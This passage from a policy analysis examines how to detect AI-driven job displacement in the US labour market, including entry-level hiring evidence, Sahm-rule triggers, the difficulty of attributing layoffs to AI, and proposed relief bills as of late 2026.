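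Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet unemployment fell to 4.0%, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Official figures show that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. In *A weakening labor market*, Gould wrote that unemployment had fallen for the "wrong" reasons.

Berger (2026) writes in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the annual fall in the labour force is probably not real. Statisticians adopt new population estimates each January but don't revise the earlier months, so the published labour force can drop that month even if nobody has left it. An experimental official series that removes this break shows growth of 337,000 over the year. With the labour force growing that slowly, a few tens of thousands of new jobs a month can hold unemployment steady. Berger therefore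 treats one month of job losses as noise in a labour market that is gradually improving.

The table adds figures from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) and hiring figures from EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). Prime-age means ages 25 to 54.

| Measure | Latest figure | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0%, the lowest since January 2025 | November |
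| Labour force participation rate | 61.8% | November |
| Prime-age employment rate | 80.7%, unchanged | November |
| Average monthly job growth over three months | 47,000 | November |
| Share of the unemployed out of work for 27 weeks or more | 28.0%, the highest since December 2021 | November |
| Hourly wages over twelve months | Up 3.0%, with inflation at 3.7% | November |
| Hires as a share of employment | 3.4% | October |
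| Job openings rate | 4.6% | October |

Finance and professional services led October's job openings, as Irwin reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026). Both fields are vulnerable to AI, so this is evidence that employers are not abandoning such work. But openings may go unfilled, and hires fell by 104,000 that month.

### Fewer young people hired

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. The study uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

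Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI. It grew by about 10% in the other occupations. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would be at 110% of its original size instead of 89%, a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

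The gap comes from hiring. Young people became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Someone who is not hired has not lost a job, so a hiring gap is not displacement in the strict sense, and a count of layoffs will not detect it.

It is less certain that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the relative fall in the most exposed fifth shrank from 18% to 9%. In a second sample it shrank from 19% to 6%, and the remaining 6% could be due to chance. The pandemic may have damaged graduates' education or job prospects independently of AI. But AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for the share of graduates may also remove some of AI's effect.

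Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) call the claim that AI caused the fall in entry-level hiring flawed, and critics have pointed to the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that higher rates poorly explain a fall concentrated in entry-level hiring. Their estimate barely changes when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, although the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and may be a poor fit for office work.

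Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. Their relative position rose by about 13 points until mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, leaving about 17 to explain.

The most serious problem in drafting a trigger is that a national survey shows a much smaller gap than the ADP records. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell relative to the least exposed by 13% in the ADP records but by only 2% in the American Community Survey, an estimate whose margin of error includes zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Changes in the survey's weighting may explain part of the difference.

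In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30% whose occupations had no measured exposure. They used the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. Both work at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and they measured exposure partly by how people use Claude at work. Unemployment had not risen significantly more in the exposed group since late 2022. People aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a monthly rate 14% lower than in 2022, a drop that was only just statistically significant.

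Their null result does not rule out real harm, because they estimate that the method can only detect a difference of about 1 percentage point or more. For a quarter of a labour force of 171 million, 1 point is more than 400,000 people.

California has turned the same idea into a monthly indicator. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) sort new benefit claims by the AI exposure of the claimant's last occupation. Statewide claims from exposed occupations had not risen noticeably by May 2026. Claims did rise among graduates in exposed occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries, which were also shedding workers they had hired during the pandemic. The researchers cite a Yale study that found no significant trend in AI exposure among unemployed Americans, and another study that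 found Danish firms adopting AI had not significantly changed their employment.

These results are compatible. Employers may be hiring fewer beginners without laying off many established workers, and some of those beginners may be finding other work or staying in education.

### The Sahm rule's record

The Sahm rule signalled every American recession from 1970 to 2020. In 2020 the April unemployment figure triggered it, but statisticians published that figure on May 8, six weeks after Congress passed its main relief law.

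The Sahm rule triggered again in July 2024. Unemployment had averaged 4.13% over the latest three months (4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%), 0.53 points above the previous year's lowest three-month average of 3.60%. The gap stayed at or above the threshold through September, but no recession followed. Sahm argued at the time that the country was not in a recession, and that immigration had made the signal overstate the labour market's weakness.

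Newcomers to the labour force can raise the unemployment rate without any layoffs. Suppose the labour force is 168 million and 3.6% are unemployed. If 1.5 million people join and only half have found work, the rate rises to 4.0% even if nobody has lost a job. Under Sahm's original plan, the 2024 signal would have triggered about $200 billion in payments to households.

The labour force is now growing slowly, so the unemployment rate may understate displacement rather than overstate it. If displaced workers retire or stop looking for work, and few newcomers are looking, unemployment may hardly rise, and a rule that gave a false alarm in 2024 could miss real displacement in 2027.

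State versions are less reliable than the national one, as Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found when they tested the same half-point rise in each state. One reason is that state samples are smaller. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of people interviewed, so a state with a fiftieth of the national sample has an error about seven times as large. If the national average is accurate to about 0.1 points, the state's is accurate to about 0.7, which is more than the half-point rise the rule is meant to detect. Statisticians use models to steady the state figures, but they later revise the results.

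The formula makes this worse because it compares today's average with the lowest of the previous twelve, which in noisy data is often too low by chance. Having fifty separate rules also makes at least one false alarm more likely. If each rule gave a false alarm in 2% of years, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a given year would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%.

### Comparing the indicators

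In the table, "manipulation" means that someone who gains or loses from the trigger could shift the figure without changing the underlying harm. The noise ratings assume national data unless the table mentions states or surveys.

| Indicator | Delay | Noise | Revision | Who is left out | Manipulation | Harm it detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, level | Days to publish, perhaps years to reach the threshold | Low | Small | People not looking for work | Hard | Lasting joblessness |
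| Unemployment, change | A month or two of averaging | Low nationally, high in states | Small, but can cross a threshold | People not looking for work | Hard | Sudden job loss |
| Insured unemployment | About two weeks | Low | Small | Anyone who can't or doesn't claim | Easy for states, which set the rules | Recent layoffs |
| Prime-age employment | Days | Low | Small | People under 25 or over 54 | Hard | Job loss, including people who give up |
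| Participation | Days | Moderate | Breaks each January | People who still look for work | Hard | Withdrawal from work, mixed with ageing and study |
| Hiring and job-finding | Days to a month | High for small groups | Moderate | Most of the self-employed | Hard | People shut out of work |
| Long-term unemployment | At least six months | Moderate | Small | People who stop looking | Hard | Failure to find new work |
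| Wages | Days | Moderate | Moderate | People without work | Hard | Lower pay |
| Labour's share of income | More than a month after each quarter | High | Large | Nobody, but the self-employed need guesswork | Owners can take pay as profit | Income moving from workers to owners |
| Employment in exposed occupations | One to two months | Low in payroll records, high in surveys | Large if methods change | Depends on the source | Easy, by relabelling jobs | Harm to particular occupations |

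Some of these figures can worsen even as people find jobs. The share of the unemployed who have been out of work for 27 weeks or more rose in 2026, which could be mistaken for lasting displacement, but Berger points out that almost all of the year's fall in unemployment was among people out of work for 14 weeks or less. If 1.9 million of 7.5 million unemployed people are long-term cases, for example, the share is 25%. If 600,000 of the others then find jobs, it rises to 28%, although nobody is worse off. A trigger should measure the long-term unemployed as a share of the whole labour force, which would barely have moved.

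Average wages have a similar flaw. In April 2020 average hourly pay rose by more than 4% because so many low-paid workers lost their jobs and dropped out of the average. If AI mainly removes junior jobs, average pay could rise for the same reason.

Employment in exposed occupations comes closest to measuring what AI does, but it would be hard to write into law. The Canaries study has changed its headline measure. Earlier versions put the relative fall at 13% and then 16%, and the new measure gives 15% for the data behind the 13% figure. About 30% of the payroll records lacked a job title, and the researchers filled in what they could from the same person's other records. The data belong to a private company, whose clients are larger than average. Californian claimants pick their old occupation from a menu, which works well for research, but they would have a reason to pick an exposed occupation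 if the choice determined whether relief was released.

The prime-age employment rate, the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, is the most useful measure to use alongside the unemployment rate. It falls when people lose jobs, whether or not they keep looking, and its age limits remove most of the effect of ageing and study. Because it is a ratio, new population estimates also change it less than they change the size of the labour force. Its main weakness is that it excludes most of the age group in which AI's effects seem to have appeared first.

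### People the standard measures miss

New graduates who can't find a first job have no previous employer, so they can't claim unemployment insurance, and the survey usually records no occupation for them. Massenkoff and McCrory give this as one reason why slower hiring may not appear as unemployment in exposed occupations. Graduates who go back to university or stop looking for work aren't counted in the unemployment rate. The share of recent graduates who are neither working nor studying would be a better measure for this group, although the survey samples are small.

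Self-employed people count as employed if they did any paid work in the survey week. A freelance translator whose income has fallen by 80% may therefore look the same in the employment figures as one who is fully booked. Tax returns would show the loss, but many months later.

Prime-age employment captures people who stop looking for work, but only until they turn 55. Older workers who retire early are harder to count because it is difficult to tell a forced retirement from a chosen one.

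Employment measures miss pay cuts among people who keep their jobs or find new ones. These cuts also have little effect on national wage figures. If 300,000 displaced workers out of 160 million take jobs that pay 30% less, average pay falls by less than 0.06%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI, but their records leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, where cuts might come first. Because unemployment figures miss pay cuts, Anthropic (2026) suggests also watching participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income, though it favours unemployment as the main trigger.

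A national indicator may be a poor trigger for helping laid-off workers whose new jobs pay less. Wage insurance can instead be based on each person's pay before and after the layoff. It costs little when few people qualify, so it can be available all the time, like regular unemployment insurance.

### When entry-level hiring falls by a fifth

Suppose that unemployment has been 4.0% for well over a year, then rises in equal steps to 4.3% over twelve months and stays there. At the start of that rise, employers cut their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations by a fifth and never restore it. Each month 5% of the young people in those occupations leave the group, because they change occupation, stop working or turn 26. Until the cut, new hires had exactly replaced them. After t months, the group's size as a percentage of its old level is

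80 + 20 × 0.95ᵗ

The group therefore shrinks slowly even though hiring falls at once. The table also assumes that the group makes up 3% of the labour force, that everyone who isn't hired stops looking for work, and that young people's employment elsewhere holds steady. All but the first three thresholds are illustrative.

| Indicator | Test | Furthest it gets | When it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule | Up 0.5 points | 0.28 points | Never |
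| Total unemployment rate | 6.5% | 4.3% | Never |
| Insured unemployment rate | 5% | About 1.5% | Never |
| Prime-age employment | Down 1 point | About 0.3 points | Never |
| Participation | Down 0.5 points in a year | About 0.2 points | Never |
| Long-term unemployment | Up 0.5% of the labour force | Less than 0.3% | Never |
| Young hires in exposed occupations | Three-month average down 15% in a year | 20% | Month 3 |
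| Young employment in exposed occupations | 15% below less exposed peers | Almost 20% | Month 28 |

Wages and labour's share would probably not react either, since so few workers are involved. If data are published a month late, the hiring test would trigger relief at the start of month 5 and the employment test at the start of month 30. The Sahm rule would catch the harm only if legislators halved its threshold to 0.25 percentage points. It would then trigger relief in month 11, but it would also respond to many small, meaningless rises in unemployment.

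The hiring test is fast, but it turns off in month 13 because it then compares low hiring with low hiring, a fault it shares with EB's look-back. It also fires in any general hiring slump. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring rates had fallen since 2022 for all age groups and at all levels of exposure. If hiring in less exposed occupations had fallen by 15% in this example, the gap due to exposure would be only about 6%.

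The third weakness is noise. Massenkoff and McCrory needed more than three years of survey data to barely distinguish a 14% fall from chance. If errors are independent from month to month, a three-month average from the same survey would have to fall by roughly a quarter to be distinguishable from chance. The survey would miss the fall in this example, so the test would need payroll or tax records.

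### A combined trigger

No single indicator detects sudden, slow and concentrated harm. A law could combine three:

- **Sudden losses:** the national Sahm rule.
- **Slow losses:** the three-month average of prime-age employment is at least 1 point below its average in the year before the law passed.
- **Losses among beginners:** employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is at least 15% below where it would be had it kept pace with less exposed occupations.

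The second signal has a fixed baseline, so it would not turn off just because a slump had lasted two or three years. The table applies all three signals to real and hypothetical cases. The last two cases use the scenario from Dynan and colleagues in which unemployment rises by 1 percentage point and participation falls by 1 percentage point, and assume that prime-age workers are affected as much as everyone else.

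| Case | Sahm rule | Prime-age employment | Young workers in exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | On | Off | Off |
| November 2026 | Off | Off | On, at 19% in June |
| A fifth fewer entry-level hires | Never | Never | From month 28 |
| Scenario 3, over ten years | Never | From year 6 | Not specified |
| Scenario 3, in one year | Months 7 to 19 | From month 8 | Not specified |

The 15% threshold was chosen with hindsight. A 10% threshold might also have turned on the third signal in 2024, when the Sahm rule gave a false alarm. The choice of data matters even more, because the gap in the American Community Survey is far below both thresholds.

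A fixed baseline also has a drawback. Prime-age employment averaged about 81.5% in 2000 and about 80% in 2007. With 2000 as the baseline, the second signal would have stayed on through the 2000s expansion, when Chinese imports were displacing workers and the Sahm rule did not trigger. But it would also have stayed on for most of the 2010s, when many of the people without jobs had left work for other reasons. Legislators would need to reset the baseline at a scheduled review, perhaps every ten years, and accept that each reset would exclude some lasting harm from the measure.

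The law must also specify how many signals must be on. Suppose that each signal gives a false alarm in 10% of harmless years and misses 40% of harmful ones, and that their errors are independent. A rule that requires at least two of the three signals then has a 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, chance of a false alarm in a harmless year. The last two columns express these errors in dollars, assuming a 5% chance of serious harm each year, a loss of $40 billion if the trigger misses it, and a loss of either $2 billion or $5 billion from a false alarm.

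| Relief starts when | False alarms | Missed alarms | Expected yearly loss, $2bn false alarm | Expected yearly loss, $5bn false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen signal is on | 10% | 40% | $0.99bn | $1.28bn |
| Any of the three is on | 27% | 6% | $0.64bn | $1.41bn |
| At least two are on | 3% | 35% | $0.76bn | $0.84bn |
| All three are on | 0.1% | 78% | $1.57bn | $1.57bn |

Releasing relief on any one signal is better than waiting for two if a false alarm costs less than about $2.5 billion, and worse if it costs more. A law can use both tests by releasing cheap relief on one signal and expensive relief on two. In November 2026 that design would have released only the first stage, and the active signal would have been a guide to whom to help. Extra weeks of unemployment benefit would do little for graduates who have never qualified for any, so the first stage would need to offer something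 like job-search help or a subsidy for employers who hire them.

Real signals are not independent: the Sahm rule and prime-age employment are both calculated from the same household survey. A bad sample or a faulty population estimate could affect both, making false alarms more common under the two-signal test, and missed alarms more common when any one signal is enough, than if they were independent. Taking prime-age employment from employers' payroll tax records would reduce the overlap, but those records arrive months later and leave out the self-employed.

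## Should help depend on proving that AI caused the job loss?

Payroll records can show that occupations exposed to AI are shrinking, but not why a particular person lost a job. A relief law could make each worker's eligibility depend on whether AI caused the layoff, as Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) did with imports, but that requires a finding about every layoff. It could instead start relief when AI seems to be displacing workers across the economy and then help anyone who loses a job, which requires only an estimate covering millions of jobs.

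### Why the cause is hard to establish

Imports leave customs records, but nobody keeps an equivalent record of tasks that move from a person to an AI system. AI also changes work without causing layoffs. An employer may leave posts empty when people quit, or give its staff different tasks. Experts in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) think changed tasks may matter more than mass unemployment. A company that uses no AI can also lay off workers after losing customers to a competitor that does.

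Employers' explanations for layoffs can overstate or understate AI's role. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is modernising than that its sales are weak. Shares in the shoemaker Allbirds rose by about 600% after it announced a switch to AI, according to CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*. A California legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), cites a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers in which 59% admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". These managers did not necessarily invent AI's role, but their emphasis on it makes the stated reason a poor guide to the main one.

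An employer that fears bad publicity or new legal duties has a reason not to name AI as the cause of a layoff. A relief law would add other incentives. Employers would name AI freely if doing so brought workers more money and cost the employer nothing, but they would give another explanation if the law charged a fee to companies that named AI.

Other shocks also overlap with AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 293,753 cuts in 2025 attributed to the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, 133,611 to restructuring, 54,836 to AI and 7,908 to tariffs. A company that cuts jobs while reorganising its offices around AI could reasonably give either AI or restructuring as the reason.

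### One layoff, several answers

Suppose an insurer employs 400 people to process claims. It buys an AI system that lets each of them handle 25% more claims. In the same year it loses customers, and the number of claims falls by 10%. It now needs 400 × 0.9 / 1.25 = 288 people. During the year 52 people leave voluntarily and the insurer doesn't replace them, so it lays off 60. The table compares this with what would have happened with only the AI system or only the fall in claims.

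| What changes | Staff needed | Staff left after 52 leave | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer claims, no AI | 360 | 348 | 0 |
| AI, same number of claims | 320 | 348 | 28 |
| Both | 288 | 348 | 60 |

None of the 60 layoffs would have happened without AI, so AI was necessary for all of them. The fall in claims was necessary for 32, because AI alone would have led to only 28. An official who split responsibility according to how many jobs each change removed would assign roughly 40 layoffs to AI. All these answers are defensible, but none identifies which of the 60 people would have kept their jobs if claims had not fallen.

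This calculation also assumes that officials know how much work the AI system saves, and the insurer holds the best evidence of that. If the customers left for a competitor that had used AI to cut its prices, AI caused the fall in claims too. The table also omits the people the insurer would have hired to replace the 52 who left.

### Asking employers for the reason

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and some states have stricter versions. Since March 2025, New York's notice form has asked employers whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff. An employer that answers yes must name the technology. A little over a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

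If even 2% of those companies had been willing to tick the box, the chance that none of the 160 would tick it would have been 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 4%. The result is good evidence that employers rarely admit to automation on this form, but weak evidence that automation rarely happens. An employment lawyer quoted in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) complains that the state has not made clear what counts or whether employers have to answer. The form also covers only large layoffs. According to a proposal for AI relief by Andrew Dunn, a Harvard law student, New York requires notice when a layoff affects a third of the workforce or at least 250 people at one site. The insurer's 60 layoffs equal 17% of its remaining claims staff, so if the claims staff were its whole workforce, it would not have to file.

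In September 2026, California passed a more demanding law, which takes effect in 2027. When AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, the notice must list the occupations affected, the job functions the technology will take over and the type of technology. The state must publish a summary every quarter. The June version of the bill covered only layoffs that automation had "caused in whole", so the insurer could have cited its lost customers and reported nothing. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), reads "in whole or in substantial part", which would probably cover all 60 layoffs.

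But the law still applies only when an employer lays off at least 50 people at one site within 30 days, as Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* confirms. The insurer could avoid it by laying off 30 people in March and 30 in May. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that earlier drafts would also have made employers report when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Legislators removed that requirement and instead asked for a state study of hiring by January 2028. The strongest evidence of harm so far concerns young people whom employers have not hired, and the new notices will not count them.

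New York's legislature has tried to go further. In June 2026 it passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The governor had not signed it by early September.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would create a national record of AI-related layoffs by requiring companies and federal agencies to report them to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026. Neither chamber had passed it by early December 2026, and both versions will lapse unless Congress acts before its current term ends in January. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor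 Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI as the bill requires. Mandatory reporting would produce more answers than New York's checkbox, but they would still come from employers with reasons to distort them.

The most widely quoted count for now comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). From January to November 2026, employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 announced job cuts, or 21% of the total, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The monthly figures vary enormously. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May (40% of that month's total), 1,265 in October (3%) and 20,992 in November (28%). AI can't have nearly stopped displacing people in October and started again in November, so the series mainly tracks when large companies announce cuts.

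Consumer goods companies announced more job cuts in November than companies in any other industry. That month, Procter & Gamble announced plans to cut between 20% and 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, partly because of AI. Some of the jobs in a monthly total may therefore not disappear for years, and Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) notes that some announced cuts never happen. The count shows that employers in more industries now give AI as a reason for cuts, but it can't measure how many people AI has displaced.

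### Cause in a trigger and cause in a claim

The reasons employers give for layoffs would make a bad trigger for relief, as well as a bad test for individual workers. Relief could start and stop erratically, and one large company could trigger it by announcing layoffs and blaming AI. If relief had been available whenever employers blamed AI for at least 20% of a month's announced cuts, it would have been on in March, April and May, off in October and on again in November.

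A trigger can compare employment in occupations with more and less exposure to AI instead of relying on employers' explanations for layoffs. The comparison may misidentify the cause of job losses, but officials don't have to determine whether each worker lost a job to AI or to a fall in sales. The table shows how a law can combine a rule for when help starts with a rule for who qualifies.

| When relief is available | Any displaced worker can claim | Only workers displaced by AI can claim |
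|---|---|---|
| Always | Regular unemployment insurance | A version of TAA for AI |
| When unemployment rises | Extended Benefits | Extra help in a slump for those who prove AI's role |
| When exposed occupations shrink | Extra help for everyone displaced during an AI shock | The same help, after an investigation of each layoff |

Only the right-hand column requires individual proof. Congress could therefore pass a law that responds specifically to AI without requiring claimants to prove that AI caused their job loss. While the trigger was active, the law would also pay people who had lost their jobs for other reasons.

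The trigger should depend on why workers lost their jobs only if those displaced by AI need a different remedy. Workers need extra weeks of benefits just as much when jobs are scarce for some other reason, so the trigger for those benefits should measure unemployment. For retraining, evidence that whole occupations are shrinking is more useful, because it suggests that waiting for employers to rehire won't work.

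### The case for cause-neutral relief

A programme that ignores why a worker lost their job can pay as soon as officials have checked the worker's earnings and the ordinary conditions for benefits. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), workers could wait months while officials investigated their petition, even though customs officials measure imports.

Providing help regardless of why a job was lost also treats equal losses equally. Two claims handlers who each earned $50,000 and have been out of work for a year have the same bills to pay and are applying for the same vacancies, even if one lost the job to an AI system and the other because the company closed. Favoring the worker displaced by AI would be even less fair if that worker had earned more. Jacob Leibenluft, a former White House budget official who wrote Equitable Growth's study of TAA, sees a "perversity" in giving a well-paid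 worker displaced by AI much more help than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason.

If help does not depend on why someone lost a job, the government also does not have to predict which occupations will suffer. About a decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would replace them. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* notes that radiology jobs are now more popular than ever, and that wage or training subsidies for radiologists would have gone to people who didn't need them. It recommends strengthening unemployment insurance instead. That would still leave out graduates with no work history and most self-employed people, so ignoring the cause of a job loss does not by itself make relief universal.

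Even with a fairly accurate test of cause, officials would make many mistakes while AI accounts for a minority of layoffs. Suppose AI causes 20 of every 100 layoffs, and officials approve 80% of the workers it displaced and wrongly approve 10% of the others. They would approve 16 workers displaced by AI and 8 who were not. A third of the recipients would not qualify, and 4 workers displaced by AI would get nothing.

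The main objection to dropping the proof requirement is cost. Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, nearly five times the number they attributed to AI. If everyone affected drew $10,000 in wage insurance, the program would cost $6.9 billion, compared with $1.4 billion if it covered only the cuts attributed to AI, and announced cuts are only a fraction of all job losses. Many of these workers would soon find work at similar pay and claim little or nothing, so the difference would be smaller.

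### The case for AI-specific relief

Braxton and Taska's research suggests that workers displaced by technology may lose more than other displaced workers. That is a good reason to give some workers more help, but a weaker reason to ask what caused the job loss. Officials can observe much of the harm directly, such as how long someone has been out of work and how much less the new job pays. But those facts emerge only after months, and a worker who needs retraining would do better to start at once.

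The political argument is that voters may support compensation for an identifiable harm more readily than higher benefits for everyone. In 1973 President Nixon proposed phasing out TAA and offering more generous unemployment benefits to all workers. Congress expanded TAA the next year instead, because it needed support for new trade negotiations. Evidence from elections suggests that TAA approvals softened the backlash against trade, though nobody knows whether similar aid would soften a backlash against AI.

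Leibenluft argues that legislators who create relief to win votes for another policy tend to neglect it afterwards. Unions called TAA "burial insurance" because it offered workers a small payment instead of protecting their jobs. Workers could respond the same way to AI relief if they saw it as payment for letting companies replace them.

A third argument is that those who gain from AI should pay for the harm it causes. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor wrote that a government could tax people who benefited from lower tariffs and compensate those who lost income, leaving nobody worse off. Dunn suggests that states could license AI companies on condition that they pay fees towards displacement benefits. In 1974 Congress created a trust fund for TAA that was supposed to grow with imports, but no administration ever put it into operation.

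However, a tax on AI companies doesn't require limiting help to workers who lost their jobs to AI. The government could tax the companies' profits and spend the money on every displaced worker, just as it taxes employers to fund benefits for people they never employed. The companies could fairly object that they were paying for layoffs they had nothing to do with. Tracing each layoff to its cause would answer that objection, but workers would have to wait while officials worked out who owed what.

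### A floor for everyone and a supplement for some

Leibenluft proposes a compromise in which all displaced workers would get much better support than they do now, and those who face unusual harm from a shock such as AI would get a supplement. To avoid long investigations, the government could presume that workers in certain high-risk occupations or industries qualify once they lose their jobs. It would also set a time limit for approving help and accept that some people who were not displaced by AI might qualify.

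This removes the need to prove that AI caused the layoff for the floor, but not for the supplement. If claims handling were on the list, all 60 of the insurer's laid-off staff would qualify without anyone asking about the lost customers, but a receptionist who lost a job because there were fewer claims handlers to support would not. Officials would decide which occupations to list instead of judging each layoff, and industries and unions would lobby them over those decisions. Workers whose jobs were similar to a listed occupation would have a reason to change how they described their work.

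Mistakes in the list would do less harm than refusals did under TAA. Including radiologists by mistake would cost almost nothing, because those who keep their jobs can't claim. Leaving out an occupation that AI was destroying would be more serious, but its workers would still get the floor. With a floor of $20,000, a wrongly excluded worker would lose a fifth of the full amount if the supplement were $5,000, but three fifths if it were $30,000, which would make eligibility worth disputing.

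Dunn's plan for "AI Adjustment Assistance" would avoid a list by automatically enrolling workers who receive a WARN notice. If it covered every such notice, it would in practice help workers whether or not AI caused their job loss, despite its name. But it would miss anyone who lost a job in a smaller layoff, such as the insurer's staff in New York.

Legislators could instead base the cash part of the supplement on the loss itself. Wage insurance already pays more to people whose earnings have fallen further, and legislators could extend benefits for people who have been out of work for six months. Officials could then use the list of high-risk occupations only to decide who gets early access to career advice and training. They could make that list broad, because many workers who don't need a course won't want to spend a year on one.

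## What do current AI proposals commit governments to do?

Among the main American proposals, a bill designed for ordinary recessions has the most precise trigger. Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced that bill, the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), in July 2025. In October 2026 he released a successor, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which adds help for workers displaced by AI.

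In June 2026, Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude, published a policy framework that matches responses to three levels of unemployment. A New Jersey bill would instead give longer benefits to people displaced by AI, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*.

| | Wyden's 2025 bill | Wyden's 2026 draft | Anthropic's framework | New Jersey bill |
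|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | State and national unemployment | Unemployment | Mainly national unemployment | Why each worker lost the job |
| Threshold | 5.5%, with tiers up to 8.5%, or the Sahm rule | 8.5% for the longest benefits | About 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks | AI displaced the worker |
| Relief | 13 to 65 extra weeks of benefits | Up to 52 weeks, and up to 26 more while retraining | Wage insurance at first, possibly a basic income at the top | 26 extra weeks of benefits |
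| Ending | When unemployment falls, with six months' grace for claimants | Some grace for claimants with unused weeks | As the labour market recovers, if it does | After 26 weeks |
| Funding | Federal | Federal, with a separate bill to tax data centres | New taxes only at the top tier | Includes an AI Displacement Account for transition programmes |
| Type | Self-executing | Self-executing for the longer benefits | Mostly advisory | A decision on each claim |

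Neither of Wyden's bills had become law by early December 2026. The 2025 bill, which had six other sponsors, went to the Finance Committee. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, supports the 2026 draft, but Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, thought it unlikely to get through a committee that Republicans control. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Wyden would have to reintroduce them in the Congress elected in November.

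### Wyden's trigger

The 2025 bill would rewrite Extended Benefits (EB) so that any one of four conditions adds 13 weeks of benefits. Three use a three-month average of total unemployment: the state's rate is at least 5.5%, the national rate is at least 5.5%, or the national rate meets the Sahm rule. The fourth is an insured unemployment rate of at least 5%. None has a look-back, so a state whose unemployment stayed at 9% would keep its extra weeks. The insured rate would count people drawing EB, as it did before 1981.

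States could not decline these tests. The federal government would pay the whole cost, which would remove the main reason states gave up the total-rate test. The bill also exempts EB from automatic spending cuts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would have to announce every month whether the Sahm condition was met, leaving officials little room to delay.

*Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), a summary by Senator Bennet's office, describes a bill that would extend unemployment benefits by 26 weeks when unemployment reaches 6.5%, 39 weeks at 7.5% and 52 weeks at 8.5%. The bill's text adds another 13 weeks to whatever this scale provides when the Sahm trigger is on and unemployment is at least 5.5%, for a maximum of 65. With 26 weeks of regular benefits, a worker could draw 91 weeks in all, not far below the 99 available after the Great Recession.

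The level tests turn off as soon as the average drops below 5.5%, although an EB period must still last at least 13 weeks. The Sahm trigger turns off only when three things are true:

- the three-month average has fallen for at least two months in a row;
- it is below 5.5%;
- it is less than 1.5 points above its level when the trigger came on.

The last condition matters only if relief began while unemployment was below 4%. If unemployment was 3.6% when relief began, for instance, the average would have to fall below 5.1%. If it was 4.2%, the limit would be 5.7%, but the 5.5% test already requires a lower average.

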